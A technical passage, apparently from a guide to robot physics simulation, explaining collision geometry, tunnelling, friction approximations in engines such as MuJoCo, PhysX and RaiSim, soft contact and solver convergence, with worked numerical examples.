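
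Convex decomposition automates this splitting. A program cuts the mesh into pieces and replaces each piece with its convex hull. An exact split usually produces too many pieces to be practical, so most programs accept pieces that are slightly concave, within a set tolerance.

A coarse split makes curved walls thicker in the simulation. Suppose a round basket has an inner radius of 10 centimetres and a wall 3 millimetres thick, and the program cuts the wall into eight equal upright pieces. The hull of each piece has a flat inner face, and the middle of that face lies 10 × (1 − cos 22.5°) = 0.76 centimetres inside the real wall. The simulated wall is 10.6 millimetres thick there, so a can would stop well before it appeared to touch anything. The error falls to 1.9 millimetres with 16 pieces and grows to 2.9 centimetres with four. However, more pieces also mean more pairs to test. Genesis' *Mesh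 processing* estimates that halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of hulls.

The result also depends on how the program measures hollowness. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search*, show that both common measures can fail:

- Some programs measure the distance between the surface of a piece and the surface of its hull. For a hollow ball with a small opening, the two surfaces nearly coincide, so the program may fill the ball. A teapot treated this way cannot hold water.
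- Others measure the difference in volume. A handle slot 10 centimetres long and 3 centimetres high in a 3-millimetre basket wall has a volume of only 9 cubic centimetres, so the program may close it. V-HACD, a program that many game engines and simulators use, measures volume and can fill the slots of a toaster or the finger rings of a pair of scissors.

CoACD compares both the surfaces and the interiors, and uses the largest distance it finds as its measure of error. So a filled region counts as an error if it extends far from the real material, even if its volume is small. Hollows smaller than the tolerance can still disappear.

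An engine can also test the triangles of a mesh directly, using a tree of boxes to find the nearby ones. This preserves every opening, but it is slow for detailed meshes and can select the wrong surface. ArtiSynth's *Contact and Collision*, from the manual of a biomechanics simulator, describes a method that pushes each corner that has entered the other mesh towards that mesh's nearest face. If the corner is deep inside and close to a sharp edge, the nearest face may be on the wrong side of the edge.

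A signed distance field gives the signed distance from any point in space to a body's surface, so the engine doesn't have to search through triangles. The engine usually stores distances on a grid in advance and interpolates between them. A lookup takes the same time however detailed the mesh is, and the contact normal is the direction in which the distance grows fastest.

For a convex body, *ContactSDF* (2024) approximates the field by the largest of the distances to the planes of its faces. For the square above, this gives

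d(x, y) = max(x − 2, −x, y − 2, −y)

At (3, 1), d is 1 and increases fastest to the right, so the nearest point of the square is 1 centimetre to the left, at (2, 1). At (3, 3), the formula also gives 1, although the corner is 1.41 centimetres away.

A distance field stored on a grid can miss thin walls. Newton recommends a field for every mesh that can collide, even if the field is coarse, with 64 cells along the longest side. For a basket 40 centimetres wide, each cell would then measure 6.25 millimetres, about twice the thickness of a 3-millimetre wall. If no grid point falls inside the wall, all the stored distances around it are positive, and the interpolated field has no wall there. With 256 cells, the spacing would be about 1.6 millimetres.

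Testing a single point against a field is simple, but testing only a mesh's corners can miss contacts between them, for instance where two edges cross. Macklin, Erleben and colleagues (2020) therefore search each element of the mesh for the point closest to the surface that the field describes.

### Tunnelling

The checks described so far happen only at separate moments, so a fast body can pass through a thin one between two checks. This is called tunnelling. For example, a ball 5 millimetres in diameter that flies towards a wall at 5 metres per second, the speed after a fall of about 1.3 metres, moves 20 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step. If the wall is 10 millimetres thick, the ball overlaps it only while the ball's centre is within a 15-millimetre stretch, which is the wall's thickness plus the ball's radius on each side. The ball jumps over this stretch in a quarter of cases, depending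 on its position at the last check before the wall, and the engine then never finds a contact.

In the other three quarters of cases, the engine detects an overlap, but in half of these the ball's centre is already past the middle of the wall. The shortest way out is then on the far side, so the solver pushes the ball through. The wall therefore stops the ball in only three of eight cases.

A step of 1 millisecond would solve this problem, because the ball would move only 5 millimetres per step and the engine would always find it before it passed the middle. However, the simulation would need four times as many steps.

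Continuous collision detection instead checks the path between two moments. In MuJoCo, an option called speculative contacts moves each shape along its current velocity and calculates when it would hit something. Suppose the ball's surface is 8 millimetres from the wall at the start of a step. The ball would reach the wall 40% of the way through the step, so the engine adds a contact immediately and the solver removes 60% of the ball's speed. The ball then travels 8 millimetres at 2 metres per second and ends the step touching the wall.

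This takes extra computation, since the engine has to enlarge the boxes of fast shapes and calculate impact times. It can also make a simulated touch sensor respond one step early. The option does not cover height fields (terrain stored as a grid of heights), signed distance fields or soft bodies. Because the calculation uses the velocity from before the step, a ball that a robot hits during the step could still pass through a wall.

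In Newton, and in MuJoCo since version 3.9, the margin adds padding to a shape, and two bodies come to rest separated by their margins. The engine lists a contact before the padded surfaces meet, once they are within an additional distance called the gap.

In Newton, a larger gap is recommended to prevent tunnelling. The ball travels 20 millimetres in one step, so the combined gap should be at least that large, and the solver has to use the listed contact to limit the speed of approach. In MuJoCo, a contact within the gap normally produces no force, so a larger gap alone would not stop the ball.

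Margins make objects thicker. A 10-millimetre peg fits into an 11-millimetre hole, but not if both have a margin of 1 millimetre. A large gap fills the contact list with pairs that never touch. Newton's default gap is 10 centimetres per shape, so the engine can list contacts between bodies 20 centimetres apart.

When Newton passes a model that contains a box to MuJoCo Warp, it sets all the model's margins to zero. Adding one box to a scene can therefore remove the margins around the robot's fingers.

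### Why the solver cannot repair wrong contacts

Erleben (2018), in *Methodology for Assessing Mesh-Based Contact Point Methods*, compared eight ways of finding contact points between meshes, using three complex test cases and a small set of simple ones. None gave correct information in every case. All eight methods were local, meaning that they derive each contact from a small part of the surfaces, and Erleben suggests that future methods use somewhat more of the surrounding geometry.

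He chose his cases to be revealing, so we can't infer from the result how often contacts go wrong in an ordinary robot scene. But sharp edges are especially difficult, and robots handle many objects that have them. Parmes' *Contact points*, from the documentation of another simulator, reports that near corners and sharp edges, rounding errors alone often produce normals in unnatural directions.

Suppose a robot drops a lid into a box, where it should rest on two 2-millimetre-wide ledges on opposite sides. After a fall of 5 centimetres, the lid moves at 1 metre per second, or 4 millimetres per step, so the engine may first detect contact when the lid is already 3 millimetres deep in the ledges. The shortest way out of each ledge is then 2 millimetres sideways rather than 3 millimetres up, so both contact normals are horizontal.

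The solver has to make sure that the lid does not move further into the ledges along these normals. A lid that falls straight down has no horizontal velocity, so it already meets this condition:

n · v_free = 0

Without friction, the exact solution is therefore a contact force of zero, and the lid keeps falling. If the engine also tries to remove the overlap, it pushes the lid from both sides, and the two pushes cancel out. A more accurate solver would return the same answer, because the error is in the normals. The false overlap that PhysX reported for RoboTwin's can was also an error in the solver's input. Virtual creatures evolved in simulation have used collision bugs to move.

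With a shorter step of 1 millisecond, the lid would be at most 1 millimetre deep in the ledges when the engine first detected the contact. The shortest way out would then be upwards, and the ledges would hold the lid.

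## Friction and non-penetration: the contact laws and their approximations

After collision detection lists the contacts, the solver computes the contact forces. Most robotics engines start from the same three laws for these forces, but most of them then relax at least one, because no known solver satisfies all three quickly and reliably in every scene. The choice of which laws to relax affects how far a simulated object slides, and in which direction.

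A 1-kilogram block slides across a level floor, initially at 1 metre per second, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.5. Friction decelerates it at μg = 4.9 metres per second squared, so it should stop after v²/(2μg) = 0.10 metres. The simulator's physics step is 4 milliseconds.

### The three laws

At each contact, f_n and f_t are the normal and tangential components of the contact force. v_n and v_t are the same components of the relative velocity at the end of the step, and d is the gap at the start of the step.

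The Signorini condition governs the normal direction:

d + v_n Δt ≥ 0,  f_n ≥ 0,  f_n (d + v_n Δt) = 0

The first part forbids overlap at the end of the step. The second allows a contact to push but not pull. The third requires either the force or the final gap to be zero, so a contact pushes only if the bodies are touching at the end of the step. For the block, together these give a normal force of 9.8 newtons, equal to its weight. The block would sink into the floor if the force were 5 newtons, and at 15 newtons it would rise, leaving the floor pushing on a block it no longer touched.

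Coulomb's law limits friction:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

The forces that satisfy this law, drawn as arrows, fill a cone around the normal called the friction cone. With μ = 0.5, its sides are 27 degrees from the normal. The floor can push the block sideways with at most 4.9 newtons.

Coulomb's law alone would not stop the block, because a friction force of zero also lies in the cone. The principle of maximum dissipation, which the French mathematician Jean-Jacques Moreau formulated, settles how strong friction is and where it points. Of all the sideways forces the cone allows, friction is the one that removes energy fastest. If the contact slides, this means

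f_t = −μ f_n v_t / |v_t|

so friction has its full strength and points exactly against the motion. It drains energy from the block at 4.9 watts at first, and more slowly as the block loses speed.

Together the laws leave three cases for each contact:

- Separating: the bodies move apart and the contact force is zero.
- Sticking: the contact point does not move, and the force can lie anywhere in the cone. If someone pushes the resting block with 3 newtons, friction answers with 3 newtons.
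- Sliding: the force lies on the surface of the cone, opposite to the motion. If someone pushes with 6 newtons, friction reaches its limit of 4.9 and the block accelerates at 1.1 metres per second squared.

The moving block goes through two of these cases, first sliding and then sticking. Friction slows it by almost 0.02 metres per second in each step, and after 50 steps its remaining speed is slightly less than one step's reduction. In the 51st step, slightly less than the maximum friction is enough to stop the block, so the contact sticks.

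### Why the exact problem is hard

The solver can't determine in advance which case applies at each contact, because the case depends on the velocity at the end of the step, and that velocity depends on forces the solver has yet to compute. A block on four corners has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of cases, and a robot hand touching an object at 20 points has about 3.5 billion.

Without friction, the solver doesn't need to search through the combinations. Moreau showed in 1966 that the frictionless problem is a convex optimisation, so any method that keeps improving its answer ends up at the right one. Friction removes this guarantee because the normal force and the friction force depend on each other. The normal force sets the friction limit μf_n, and friction can change the normal force in turn. When someone drags the block by a string at half its height, for example, friction at the bottom tips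 it slightly forward and presses its front corners harder into the floor. As Beker and colleagues explain, the whole step would be one convex problem if each contact's friction limit and sliding direction were known in advance. The solver has to find these together with the forces, and the combined problem is not convex.

The laws of rigid-body contact with friction may not determine a single motion. In 1872 John Jellett described cases in which they allow more than one, and in 1895 Paul Painlevé found configurations in which they allow none. Almost a century later, David Baraff proved that deciding whether finite forces satisfy the laws at a given instant is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Engines that advance in time steps avoid Painlevé's paradox by letting velocities jump within a step, but according to Beker and colleagues, no known method is always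 fast for the step-by-step version either.

The contact forces can be ambiguous even when the motion is uniquely determined. The resting block weighs 9.8 newtons. Each of its four corners could carry a quarter of that, or two opposite corners could carry half each and the others nothing. The block stays still in both cases, but a simulated force sensor under one corner could read 2.5 newtons, 4.9 or zero, depending on how the solver reached its answer.

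### A pyramid instead of a cone

For a given normal force, the sideways forces that Coulomb's law allows form a disc. The oldest approximation replaces this disc with a polygon, usually a square, which turns the friction cone into a four-sided pyramid. All the conditions are then linear, and each time step becomes a linear complementarity problem. The usual version of this problem always has a solution, which a method from the 1960s finds in a finite number of operations.

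However, a square has corners, so friction now depends on direction. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the square surrounds the disc, and each of the two sideways components can independently reach μf_n. The friction on a block sliding along one of the pyramid's axes is still 4.9 newtons. Along the diagonal, both components reach their limit together, so the friction is √2 times too strong and the block stops after 0.07 metres instead of 0.10.

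A block that starts moving in a direction between the axis and the diagonal also changes direction as it slides. If it starts at 30 degrees to an axis, its velocity has components of 0.87 and 0.50 metres per second. Friction slows both components at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first and the block ends up sliding parallel to the axis. It stops 8 centimetres from its starting point, in a direction 18 degrees from the axis, and almost 3 centimetres from where it should be.

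Other engines fit the square inside the disc. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a pyramid of this kind, with "mild direction dependence in friction". For fast sliding, the dependence is stronger than "mild" suggests. With four edges, the friction along the diagonal is 29% too weak, and the block would slide 14 centimetres. The 30-degree block's path now bends towards the diagonal instead of the axis, and the block travels more than 13 centimetres. Two engines could therefore both use a friction pyramid with μ = 0.5 and compute distances that differ by a factor of two for the same slide.

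More sides reduce the error. An octagon inside the disc makes friction at most 8% too weak, but each extra side adds an unknown at every contact. Beker and colleagues place PhysX, ODE, DART and some of Bullet's solvers in the linear group. ODE and DART are older open-source engines for robotics. Bullet and ODE limit the two sideways components separately, as in the version with the larger square.

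### A convex problem and a hovering block

In 2006 Mihai Anitescu published a different approximation, which keeps the round friction cone and makes each time step a convex optimization problem. Apart from a correction for existing gaps and overlaps, the solver picks the forces in the cone that leave the bodies with the least kinetic energy at the end of the step. MuJoCo, Drake and the vehicle simulator Chrono use versions of this method.

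Ordinary friction also removes energy, but here the solver can increase the normal force to get more friction. Pushing the block up slightly harder than its weight requires adds some energy of upward motion. It also raises the friction limit, and the extra friction removes more energy than the upward motion adds. The energy is therefore lowest at a force that lifts the block off the floor.

In the equations, the approximation changes the first part of the Signorini condition. Divided by the length of the step, the exact version requires

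d/Δt + v_n ≥ 0

and the approximate version requires

d/Δt + v_n ≥ μ |v_t|

A block that slides without rising or falling satisfies the new condition at a height of

d = μ |v_t| Δt

At 1 metre per second, the block initially hovers 0.5 × 1 × 0.004 = 0.002 metres, or 2 millimetres, above the floor. Contact forces still act across the gap, supporting the block's weight and slowing it. The block sinks as it slows and touches the floor when it stops, after sliding the correct 10 centimetres. A resting or sticking object does not hover, because v_t is zero and the two conditions coincide.

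That smooth motion assumes the block already has its 2 millimetres of clearance. If it starts flat on the floor at full speed, the new condition immediately requires an upward velocity. Solving the first step for rigid contact gives an upward velocity of 0.39 metres per second and reduces the forward speed from 1 to 0.78. The block loses 23% of its kinetic energy in one step, instead of the correct 4%. It then flies for about 80 milliseconds without any friction and reaches a height of almost 9 millimetres before it settles into hovering. A shorter step lowers the hovering height but hardly changes this first hop.

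Beker and colleagues trace both effects to one missing term, the de Saxcé correction. It adds μ|v_t| to the left side of the approximate condition, which cancels the right side and restores the Signorini condition. Engines leave the term out because it makes the problem non-convex, but a solver can restore it iteratively. The solver starts with an estimate of the sliding speed, holds the correction fixed, solves the resulting convex problem, and uses the new sliding speed in the next round. For the block on the floor, with an initial estimate of 1 metre per second, the first round gives a vertical speed of 8 millimetres per second downwards instead of 390 upwards. The second round leaves less than 2 millimetres per second. If the values stop changing, they satisfy all three laws.

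The simulator Simple works this way, and Kamino, one of the solvers in Newton, later adopted the same method. It requires more computation and no longer comes with a proof that the iterations always converge.

### RaiSim's model

RaiSim, an engine known for training four-legged robots, corrects the hovering differently. It provisionally classifies each contact as separating, sticking or sliding. For a sliding contact, it looks only at forces in the cone that leave the normal velocity at zero, and applies the one that leaves the least kinetic energy. The block can no longer gain friction by lifting off, so the Signorini condition holds again.

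The contact forces that produce zero normal velocity lie in a plane that cuts through the friction cone. If sideways forces don't affect the normal velocity, the plane is level and the cut is a circle, so friction points directly against the motion. But at the corner of a block, a sideways force also turns the block, which moves the corner up or down. This tilts the plane and makes the cut an ellipse. The force on this ellipse that leaves the least energy no longer points directly against the motion, which violates the principle of maximum dissipation.

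Le Lidec and colleagues give a formula for the deviation, which for a cube with μ = 0.5 puts the friction at each corner about 11 degrees off the line of motion. The sideways components at the left and right corners cancel, leaving the friction 2% too weak. The cube slides about 2 millimetres too far, a much smaller error than the pyramid can cause.

| Model | Law it changes | What happens to the block | Engines |
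|---|---|---|---|
| Exact laws | None | Stops after 10 cm | Kamino, Simple, Dojo, Siconos |
| Pyramid | Coulomb's cone, and with it the direction of friction | Stops after 7 to 14 cm, and may veer | PhysX, ODE, DART, Bullet |
| Convex approximation | Signorini condition | Stops after 10 cm, but hovers or hops | MuJoCo, Drake, Chrono |
| RaiSim's model | Maximum dissipation | Stops about 2 mm late | RaiSim |

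The table is a simplification, because real engines mix these ideas. Genesis combines a friction pyramid with a soft convex solver like MuJoCo's. In their overview of simulators, Beker and colleagues list RaiSim among the engines with exact laws, although their text explains that it modifies the third law. They also warn that each engine is matched only to its nearest textbook model.

### Experiments with cubes and a walking robot

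Le Lidec and colleagues tested the approximations by implementing them all in the same software, with the same collision detection and, unless they state otherwise, a time step of 1 millisecond. This isolates the contact model, but "RaiSim" and "Drake" in their results are re-implementations and may behave differently from the original engines.

In the first experiment, a cube started on a plane with a sideways velocity and slid to a stop. With the friction pyramid, the cube drifted off its straight path. With the convex approximation, it bounced, and its energy differed clearly from the value the laws predict. RaiSim's model came closer but removed energy too slowly. Only the exact laws, solved contact by contact, closely matched the prediction.

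In the second experiment, a force that grows steadily from 0 to 20 newtons over one second drags a cube from rest. The cube has a mass of 1 kilogram, sides of 20 centimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.4. It sticks for roughly a quarter of a second, then slides. By the end it should be moving at about 6.5 metres per second. The researchers chose this high speed to make the errors easy to see. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the cube would then hover 2.6 millimetres above the plane.

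They ran the convex approximation with several step sizes and compared each path with one computed from the exact laws at a step of 0.01 milliseconds. The error grew in proportion to the step, which fits the formula for the hovering height. The gentle start also matters, because the dragged cube speeds up from zero and its height grows gradually, whereas the cube in the first experiment starts at full speed and is thrown upwards.

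The dragged cube also showed the ambiguity of contact forces. While it stuck, solvers that handle one contact at a time produced opposing forces at its corners, as though stretching it, but these did not affect its motion. Under the exact laws, the opposing forces vanished once the cube slid, but under RaiSim's model they persisted. They would matter to anyone comparing simulated forces with real sensor readings.

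For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors. Its controller repeatedly planned the next movements from the robot's current state. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the contact model hardly affected the walking speed, because the feet rarely slipped. On slippery ground with a coefficient of 0.3 and bumps of around 10 centimetres, the speeds under the convex approximation and RaiSim's model differed significantly from the speed under the exact laws.

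The comparison shows that the choice of model can change how a robot walks on difficult ground. It included no physical robot, so it doesn't show which model would best predict the behavior of a real Solo-12. The exact model was also an imperfect reference, because its solver sometimes ran out of iterations on the bumpy ground. The researchers conclude that no existing method is fully satisfactory.

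### Whether hovering matters

Le Lidec and colleagues write that it is still under debate whether hovering rules out the convex approximation for robotics. MuJoCo's documentation describes the effects as "numerically small yet undesirable" but argues that they have little practical relevance, because the criticism assumes perfectly rigid bodies. Real materials give a little, and designers usually make a robot's feet and fingertips soft. A soft pad keeps pushing while the bodies move apart, which the Signorini condition forbids. An object that has sunk slightly into a soft surface should also rise a bit when pushed sideways. On this view, the approximation is more realistic than the Signorini condition.

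This is a good argument for some lift, but not for the amount. A rubber foot rises by an amount that depends on its stiffness and load, whereas the hovering height for rigid contact depends on the physics step. The same block on the same floor hovers at 2 millimetres with a 4-millisecond step and at 0.5 millimetres with a 1-millisecond step. A developer who lengthens the step to speed up training would also raise every sliding object.

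The gap is tiny at the speeds of most manipulation. With μ = 0.5 and a 2-millisecond step, an object that slips through a robot's fingers at 5 centimetres per second stays 0.05 millimetres away from them. Errors in the collision shapes are often a hundred times larger. But for a peg that slides along both sides of a hole at that speed, the two gaps add up to 0.1 millimetres, which may be all the clearance a precisely fitting peg has. The peg would then meet resistance in the simulator that a real peg wouldn't. A simulated foot that skids over rough ground at 1 metre per second meets too little resistance, because it hovers over small bumps that would catch a real foot.

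Planning methods can evidently tolerate the approximation. Jin (2024), in *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation*, simplified it further so that a formula gives the next state without a solver. Jin presents the model as a lightweight substitute for use in planning and does not claim that it can compete with accurate simulators. A controller based on this model turned objects with robot hands and fingers, and succeeded in 96.5% of trials on average. It replanned 50 to 100 times a second from the object's actual position, so small errors in the predicted motion had little time to build up. A policy that trains for millions of steps in the approximate physics gets no such correction from outside the simulator.

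Beker and colleagues recommend the convex approximation, with some added softness, when speed and robustness matter most, as in reinforcement learning. For grasping and for moving objects within a hand, they recommend the exact laws. Hovering is only part of their reason. The added softness also makes held objects creep, so that a pen between two fingers slowly slides down however hard the fingers press. (Justin Carpentier is an author of this tutorial, of the comparison by Le Lidec and colleagues, and of Simple, which uses the exact laws, so the two papers aren't independent voices in the debate.)

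Hovering seems a minor error for walking on firm ground and for slow handling of objects with generous clearances. It is worth checking for when objects slide fast, when parts fit tightly, or when a sliding object has to stay in contact with an uneven surface. A simple check is to halve the physics step and see whether the result changes.

### What Coulomb's law leaves out

An engine that solved all three laws exactly would still simulate idealised friction, because the friction formula uses the same coefficient at rest and in motion, at every speed, in every direction and under every load.

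Real surfaces usually grip better before they start to slide. Suppose someone slowly tilts a board with a block on it, and the friction coefficients are those from the ball-and-cubes experiment, 0.65 at rest and 0.45 in motion. The block starts to slide at 33 degrees, then accelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared and covers 20 centimetres in the first half-second. With a single coefficient of 0.65, it also starts at 33 degrees but barely accelerates, and with a single coefficient of 0.45, it starts at 24 degrees.

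For a gripper, the difference matters when a grasp begins to fail. Two fingers that squeeze a can just hard enough to hold it lose about 30% of their friction when it starts to slip. The can then falls at almost a third of gravitational acceleration, and the fingers have to squeeze 44% harder just to stop it speeding up. In a simulator with one coefficient, a slight extra squeeze stops the slip immediately. A policy trained there could learn to hold objects with very little force and react late. The missing drop in friction makes no difference if the robot always grips with a wide margin, or if its feet never slip.

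The drop in friction also causes stick-slip motion, in which a surface alternately sticks and slides. A real fingertip dragging a book across a table can judder this way while the simulated fingertip moves smoothly.

Rubber also departs from the law in that its friction coefficient usually falls as the pressure rises, so doubling the grip force less than doubles the friction. A coefficient measured under a light load will then be too high for a heavy one.

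A single contact point also cannot resist twisting about the contact normal, because Coulomb friction at a point provides only a sideways force. Real fingertips flatten against an object and touch it over a small area, which lets friction resist twisting. A round patch with a radius of 5 millimetres, pressed with 10 newtons and with μ = 0.5, can resist a torque of about 0.017 newton-metres. Two such fingers can hold a 60-gram marker level by a point 3 centimetres from its centre of mass. With one contact point per finger, the marker swings down until its centre of mass hangs below the grip. Some engines, including MuJoCo, therefore let the user add separate friction coefficients for twisting and rolling.

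Some surfaces, such as wood with a strong grain or brushed fabric, have friction that depends on direction. *Contact and Friction Simulation for Computer Graphics* (Andrews, Erleben and Ferguson, 2022) covers models for such materials among its advanced topics. A friction pyramid also favours some directions, but it is not a substitute for these models, because its strong and weak directions depend on the axes the engine assigns to the contact. On a wooden board, they follow the grain and turn with the board.

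## Removing overlap and advancing time: soft contacts, solvers and step size

Simulated bodies often overlap, although the contact laws forbid it. An engine measures gaps and normals at the start of a physics step, so a gripper finger closing at half a metre per second can be a millimetre inside the can before the engine finds the contact. Other overlaps come from badly chosen starting states, false collision reports, or a solver that stopped too early. An engine could move the bodies back to the surface after each step, but Le Lidec and colleagues point out that this requires repeating the collision detection, which takes too long for robotics. Most engines therefore remove overlap by changing the bodies' velocities, and these changes persist after the step ends.

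### Removing an overlap at once or gradually

A 1-kilogram block sits 2 millimetres deep in the floor, and the physics step lasts 2 milliseconds. The exact non-penetration condition, d/Δt + v_n ≥ 0, requires the block to be out by the end of the step, so the solver gives it an upward speed of

overlap / step = 0.002 m / 0.002 s = 1 m/s

The block ends the step exactly on the floor, but it keeps its speed and rises 5 centimetres. The correction gave it 0.5 joules, although lifting it 2 millimetres takes only 0.02.

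A shorter step makes this worse. With a step of 1 millisecond, the same overlap produces 2 metres per second and a jump of 20 centimetres. Overlaps from ordinary motion are less dangerous because they shrink with the step. A block that hits the floor at 1 metre per second leaves it at no more than 1 metre per second, which looks like a bounce. An overlap written into the starting state stays the same size whatever the step, so shortening the step to make a scene more stable may make its objects jump higher.

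Many engines remove only part of the overlap in each step. ODE and Bullet have an error reduction parameter α, which changes the required speed to α × overlap / step. Beker and colleagues explain that with α = 0.5, the overlap halves in every step if the contact stays active, for example when a gripper keeps pressing. A loose object gets out sooner because only gravity slows it after the first push. Kamino applies the reduction only to existing overlaps. Bodies that are still apart may close the whole gap in one step, but may not overlap.

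Removing only a fraction of a deep overlap can still push objects apart too fast. Removing 20% of a 2-centimetre overlap within 2 milliseconds takes a speed of 2 metres per second. Some engines therefore let the user limit the separation speed, a setting that PhysX calls the maximum depenetration velocity. However, deep overlaps then last longer. With a limit of 0.1 metres per second, an object that starts 2 centimetres inside a table needs 0.2 seconds to get out, and the policy has to act while the object is still partly inside the table. False overlaps also still push the object, only more slowly.

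For the block in the floor, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Highest upward speed | What the block does |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction in one step | 1 m/s | Jumps 5 cm |
| 20% of the overlap per step | 0.2 m/s | Rises 0.2 mm above the floor |
| Speed limit of 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | Rises 0.4 mm above the floor |
| MuJoCo's soft contact, default time constant | 0.03 m/s | Settles 0.2 mm deep |

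### MuJoCo's soft contact

MuJoCo removes an overlap with a damped spring, which two groups of settings control. The first, solref, holds a time constant T (0.02 seconds by default) and a damping ratio (1 by default, at which the contact settles without bouncing). The second, solimp, sets the impedance d, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of the contact. By default, d rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at an overlap of 1 millimetre.

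If the impedance is constant and the damping ratio is 1, the formulas in the MuJoCo documentation reduce to

a + 2v/T + r/T² = (1 − d) a_free

where r is the overlap, v and a are the speed and acceleration into the surface, and a_free is the acceleration the object would have without the contact. An impedance of 0.95 lets 5% of gravity through, and the spring balances it at a depth of 0.05 × 9.8 × 0.02² = 0.0002 metres, or 0.2 millimetres.

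The equation contains accelerations instead of forces, so a 10-gram ball and a 10-kilogram ball sink equally deep into the floor under their own weight. But an extra force accelerates a light ball more, so a downward push of 1 newton presses a 10-gram ball 2.2 millimetres into the floor and a 1-kilogram ball only 0.2 millimetres. A box resting on four corners sinks only about a quarter as far as it would on one contact point, because MuJoCo makes each contact strong enough to carry the whole object.

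Impacts cause deeper overlap. With the default time constant, an object that hits a surface at 1 metre per second sinks about 7 millimetres into it. Many basket walls are thinner than that, so the solver may push the object out on the far side.

A shorter time constant T makes the contact harder. At 4 milliseconds, the resting depth is 25 times smaller than at the default. According to the documentation, T should be at least twice the physics step Δt, and MuJoCo enforces this minimum unless the user turns the check off. The limit follows from the damping term, which reduces the speed v by 2vΔt/T in one step. This is the entire speed when T is 2Δt, and a shorter T would reverse the motion.

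Other engines use related models with their own settings. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes a formulation very similar to MuJoCo's. Newton lets users specify a stiffness and a damping value, which it converts to solref for MuJoCo. If either value is zero or negative, Newton uses MuJoCo's defaults, so someone who sets the damping to zero to make a ball bounce will get a ball that hardly bounces.

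### Why held objects creep

MuJoCo's friction is soft too. There is no sideways overlap to remove, so the spring term disappears from the equation. An object that hangs in a gripper then slips at a steady speed of

v = (1 − d) g T / 2

With an impedance of 0.95 and the default time constant, the object creeps at 5 millimetres per second if a single contact carries the whole weight. Two fingers with one contact point each share the weight and halve the speed, but the object still slides 2.5 centimetres in ten seconds. These figures are for the round friction cone and differ somewhat for MuJoCo's default, a pyramid. The formula contains neither the friction coefficient nor the grip force, so a tighter grip doesn't slow the creep.

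Le Lidec and colleagues tested the effect of softness on the four-legged robot Solo-12 as it stood still under a horizontal force. When they softened the contacts in the sideways direction, dry friction disappeared and the contact points oscillated instead of staying put. They object that MuJoCo derives the softness from the masses involved instead of the materials, and they regard this softness as a numerical trick that makes the equations easier to solve. They consider Drake's way of setting it more physical.

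MuJoCo's developers justify soft contacts by noting that real feet and fingertips are soft. This supports softness perpendicular to the surface better than sideways softness, because a rubber pad under a sideways load shears a little and then holds, whereas the simulated contact keeps sliding.

To reduce creep, the MuJoCo documentation recommends the round friction cone, a high value of impratio (a setting that makes friction harder than the normal contact), and a very small solver tolerance. If that isn't enough, MuJoCo can run an extra pass called noslip, which recomputes the friction forces without any softness. MuJoCo Warp doesn't have this pass. The documentation calls noslip ad hoc and reports that it sometimes makes scenes with many interacting contacts unstable.

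### Contact as pressure over an area

With soft contact points, the strength of a contact depends partly on how many points the collision detector reports. If a box slides over a table edge and the detector goes from reporting four points to two, the forces change abruptly, even though the contact area has shrunk gradually.

The pressure-field model, which Drake calls hydroelastic contact, avoids this. Each body has a pressure defined throughout its interior, zero at the surface and increasing with depth. When two bodies overlap, the engine finds the surface where their pressures are equal and divides it into small pieces. It multiplies the pressure on each piece by the piece's area to get a normal force. Each piece also has its own friction.

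A 1-kilogram block with a base of 10 by 10 centimetres sits on a rigid floor, and the pressure inside the block increases by 2,000 pascals per millimetre of depth. Supporting its weight takes an average pressure of 981 pascals, so the block sinks about 0.5 millimetres into the floor. If it tilts by 0.2 degrees, the pressure rises to about 1,330 pascals under the lower edge and falls to about 630 under the upper edge, which pushes the block back upright. As the block slides over a table edge, the supported area shrinks continuously and the forces change smoothly.

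The model also needs no separate coefficient to make a fingertip resist twisting, because the pieces away from the centre have their own friction.

The bodies still don't deform. The pressure at a given depth is a fixed property of each body, so the model doesn't compute how a real pad bulges or how one dent affects the material next to it. The user must choose the stiffness, and steel parts need a very high value, which makes the equations harder to solve. Finding the surface of equal pressure also takes more computation than finding a few contact points.

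### How solvers work and what happens when they stop early

Each contact force affects the others, so most solvers start with a guess and improve it repeatedly. The most common method in physics engines, projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), visits the contacts in turn and calculates the force needed at each one if all the other forces were already right. If the contact law doesn't allow that force, for example because the contact would have to pull, PGS replaces it with the nearest allowed force. One pass through all the contacts is called a sweep.

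Consider a block of mass M that rests on a block of mass m. F₁ is the force between the floor and the lower block, and F₂ is the force between the two blocks. In each sweep, PGS computes

F₁ = m g + F₂

F₂ = F₁ M / (m + M)

If each block weighs 10 newtons and both forces start at zero, F₁ is 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 after the first four sweeps and approaches the correct value of 20. A solver that stops after four sweeps leaves a sixteenth of the weight unsupported, so the stack accelerates downwards at a sixteenth of g. The engine has to correct the resulting overlap in the next step, which can make a stack look spongy or jittery. In a grip, a normal force that is too low also lowers the friction limit, and the object slips.

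Engines reduce this problem with a warm start, where the solver begins with the forces from the previous step. If little has changed, it only has to make small corrections. The MuJoCo documentation reports that ten sweeps are enough in practice for typical robot models.

### Heavy objects on light ones

In the two-block example, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by M/(m + M). For equal masses, this factor is one half, so seven sweeps bring the error below 1%. For a 5-kilogram crate on a 10-gram can, it takes about 2,300 sweeps, but two are enough if the can is on top.

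Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. With these masses, each PGS sweep in the simplified example would remove only a millionth of the error. If the solver started from zero, the floor would support about 1% of the weight after 10,000 sweeps, the maximum in their experiments. Their cubes had more contact points than the simplified example, but PGS still failed, as did RaiSim's solver, which also processes one contact at a time. Both reached the maximum number of iterations, and the cubes moved unrealistically. Newton's method and ADMM, which treat all the contacts together, handled the stack. PGS became more accurate as the two masses became more similar.

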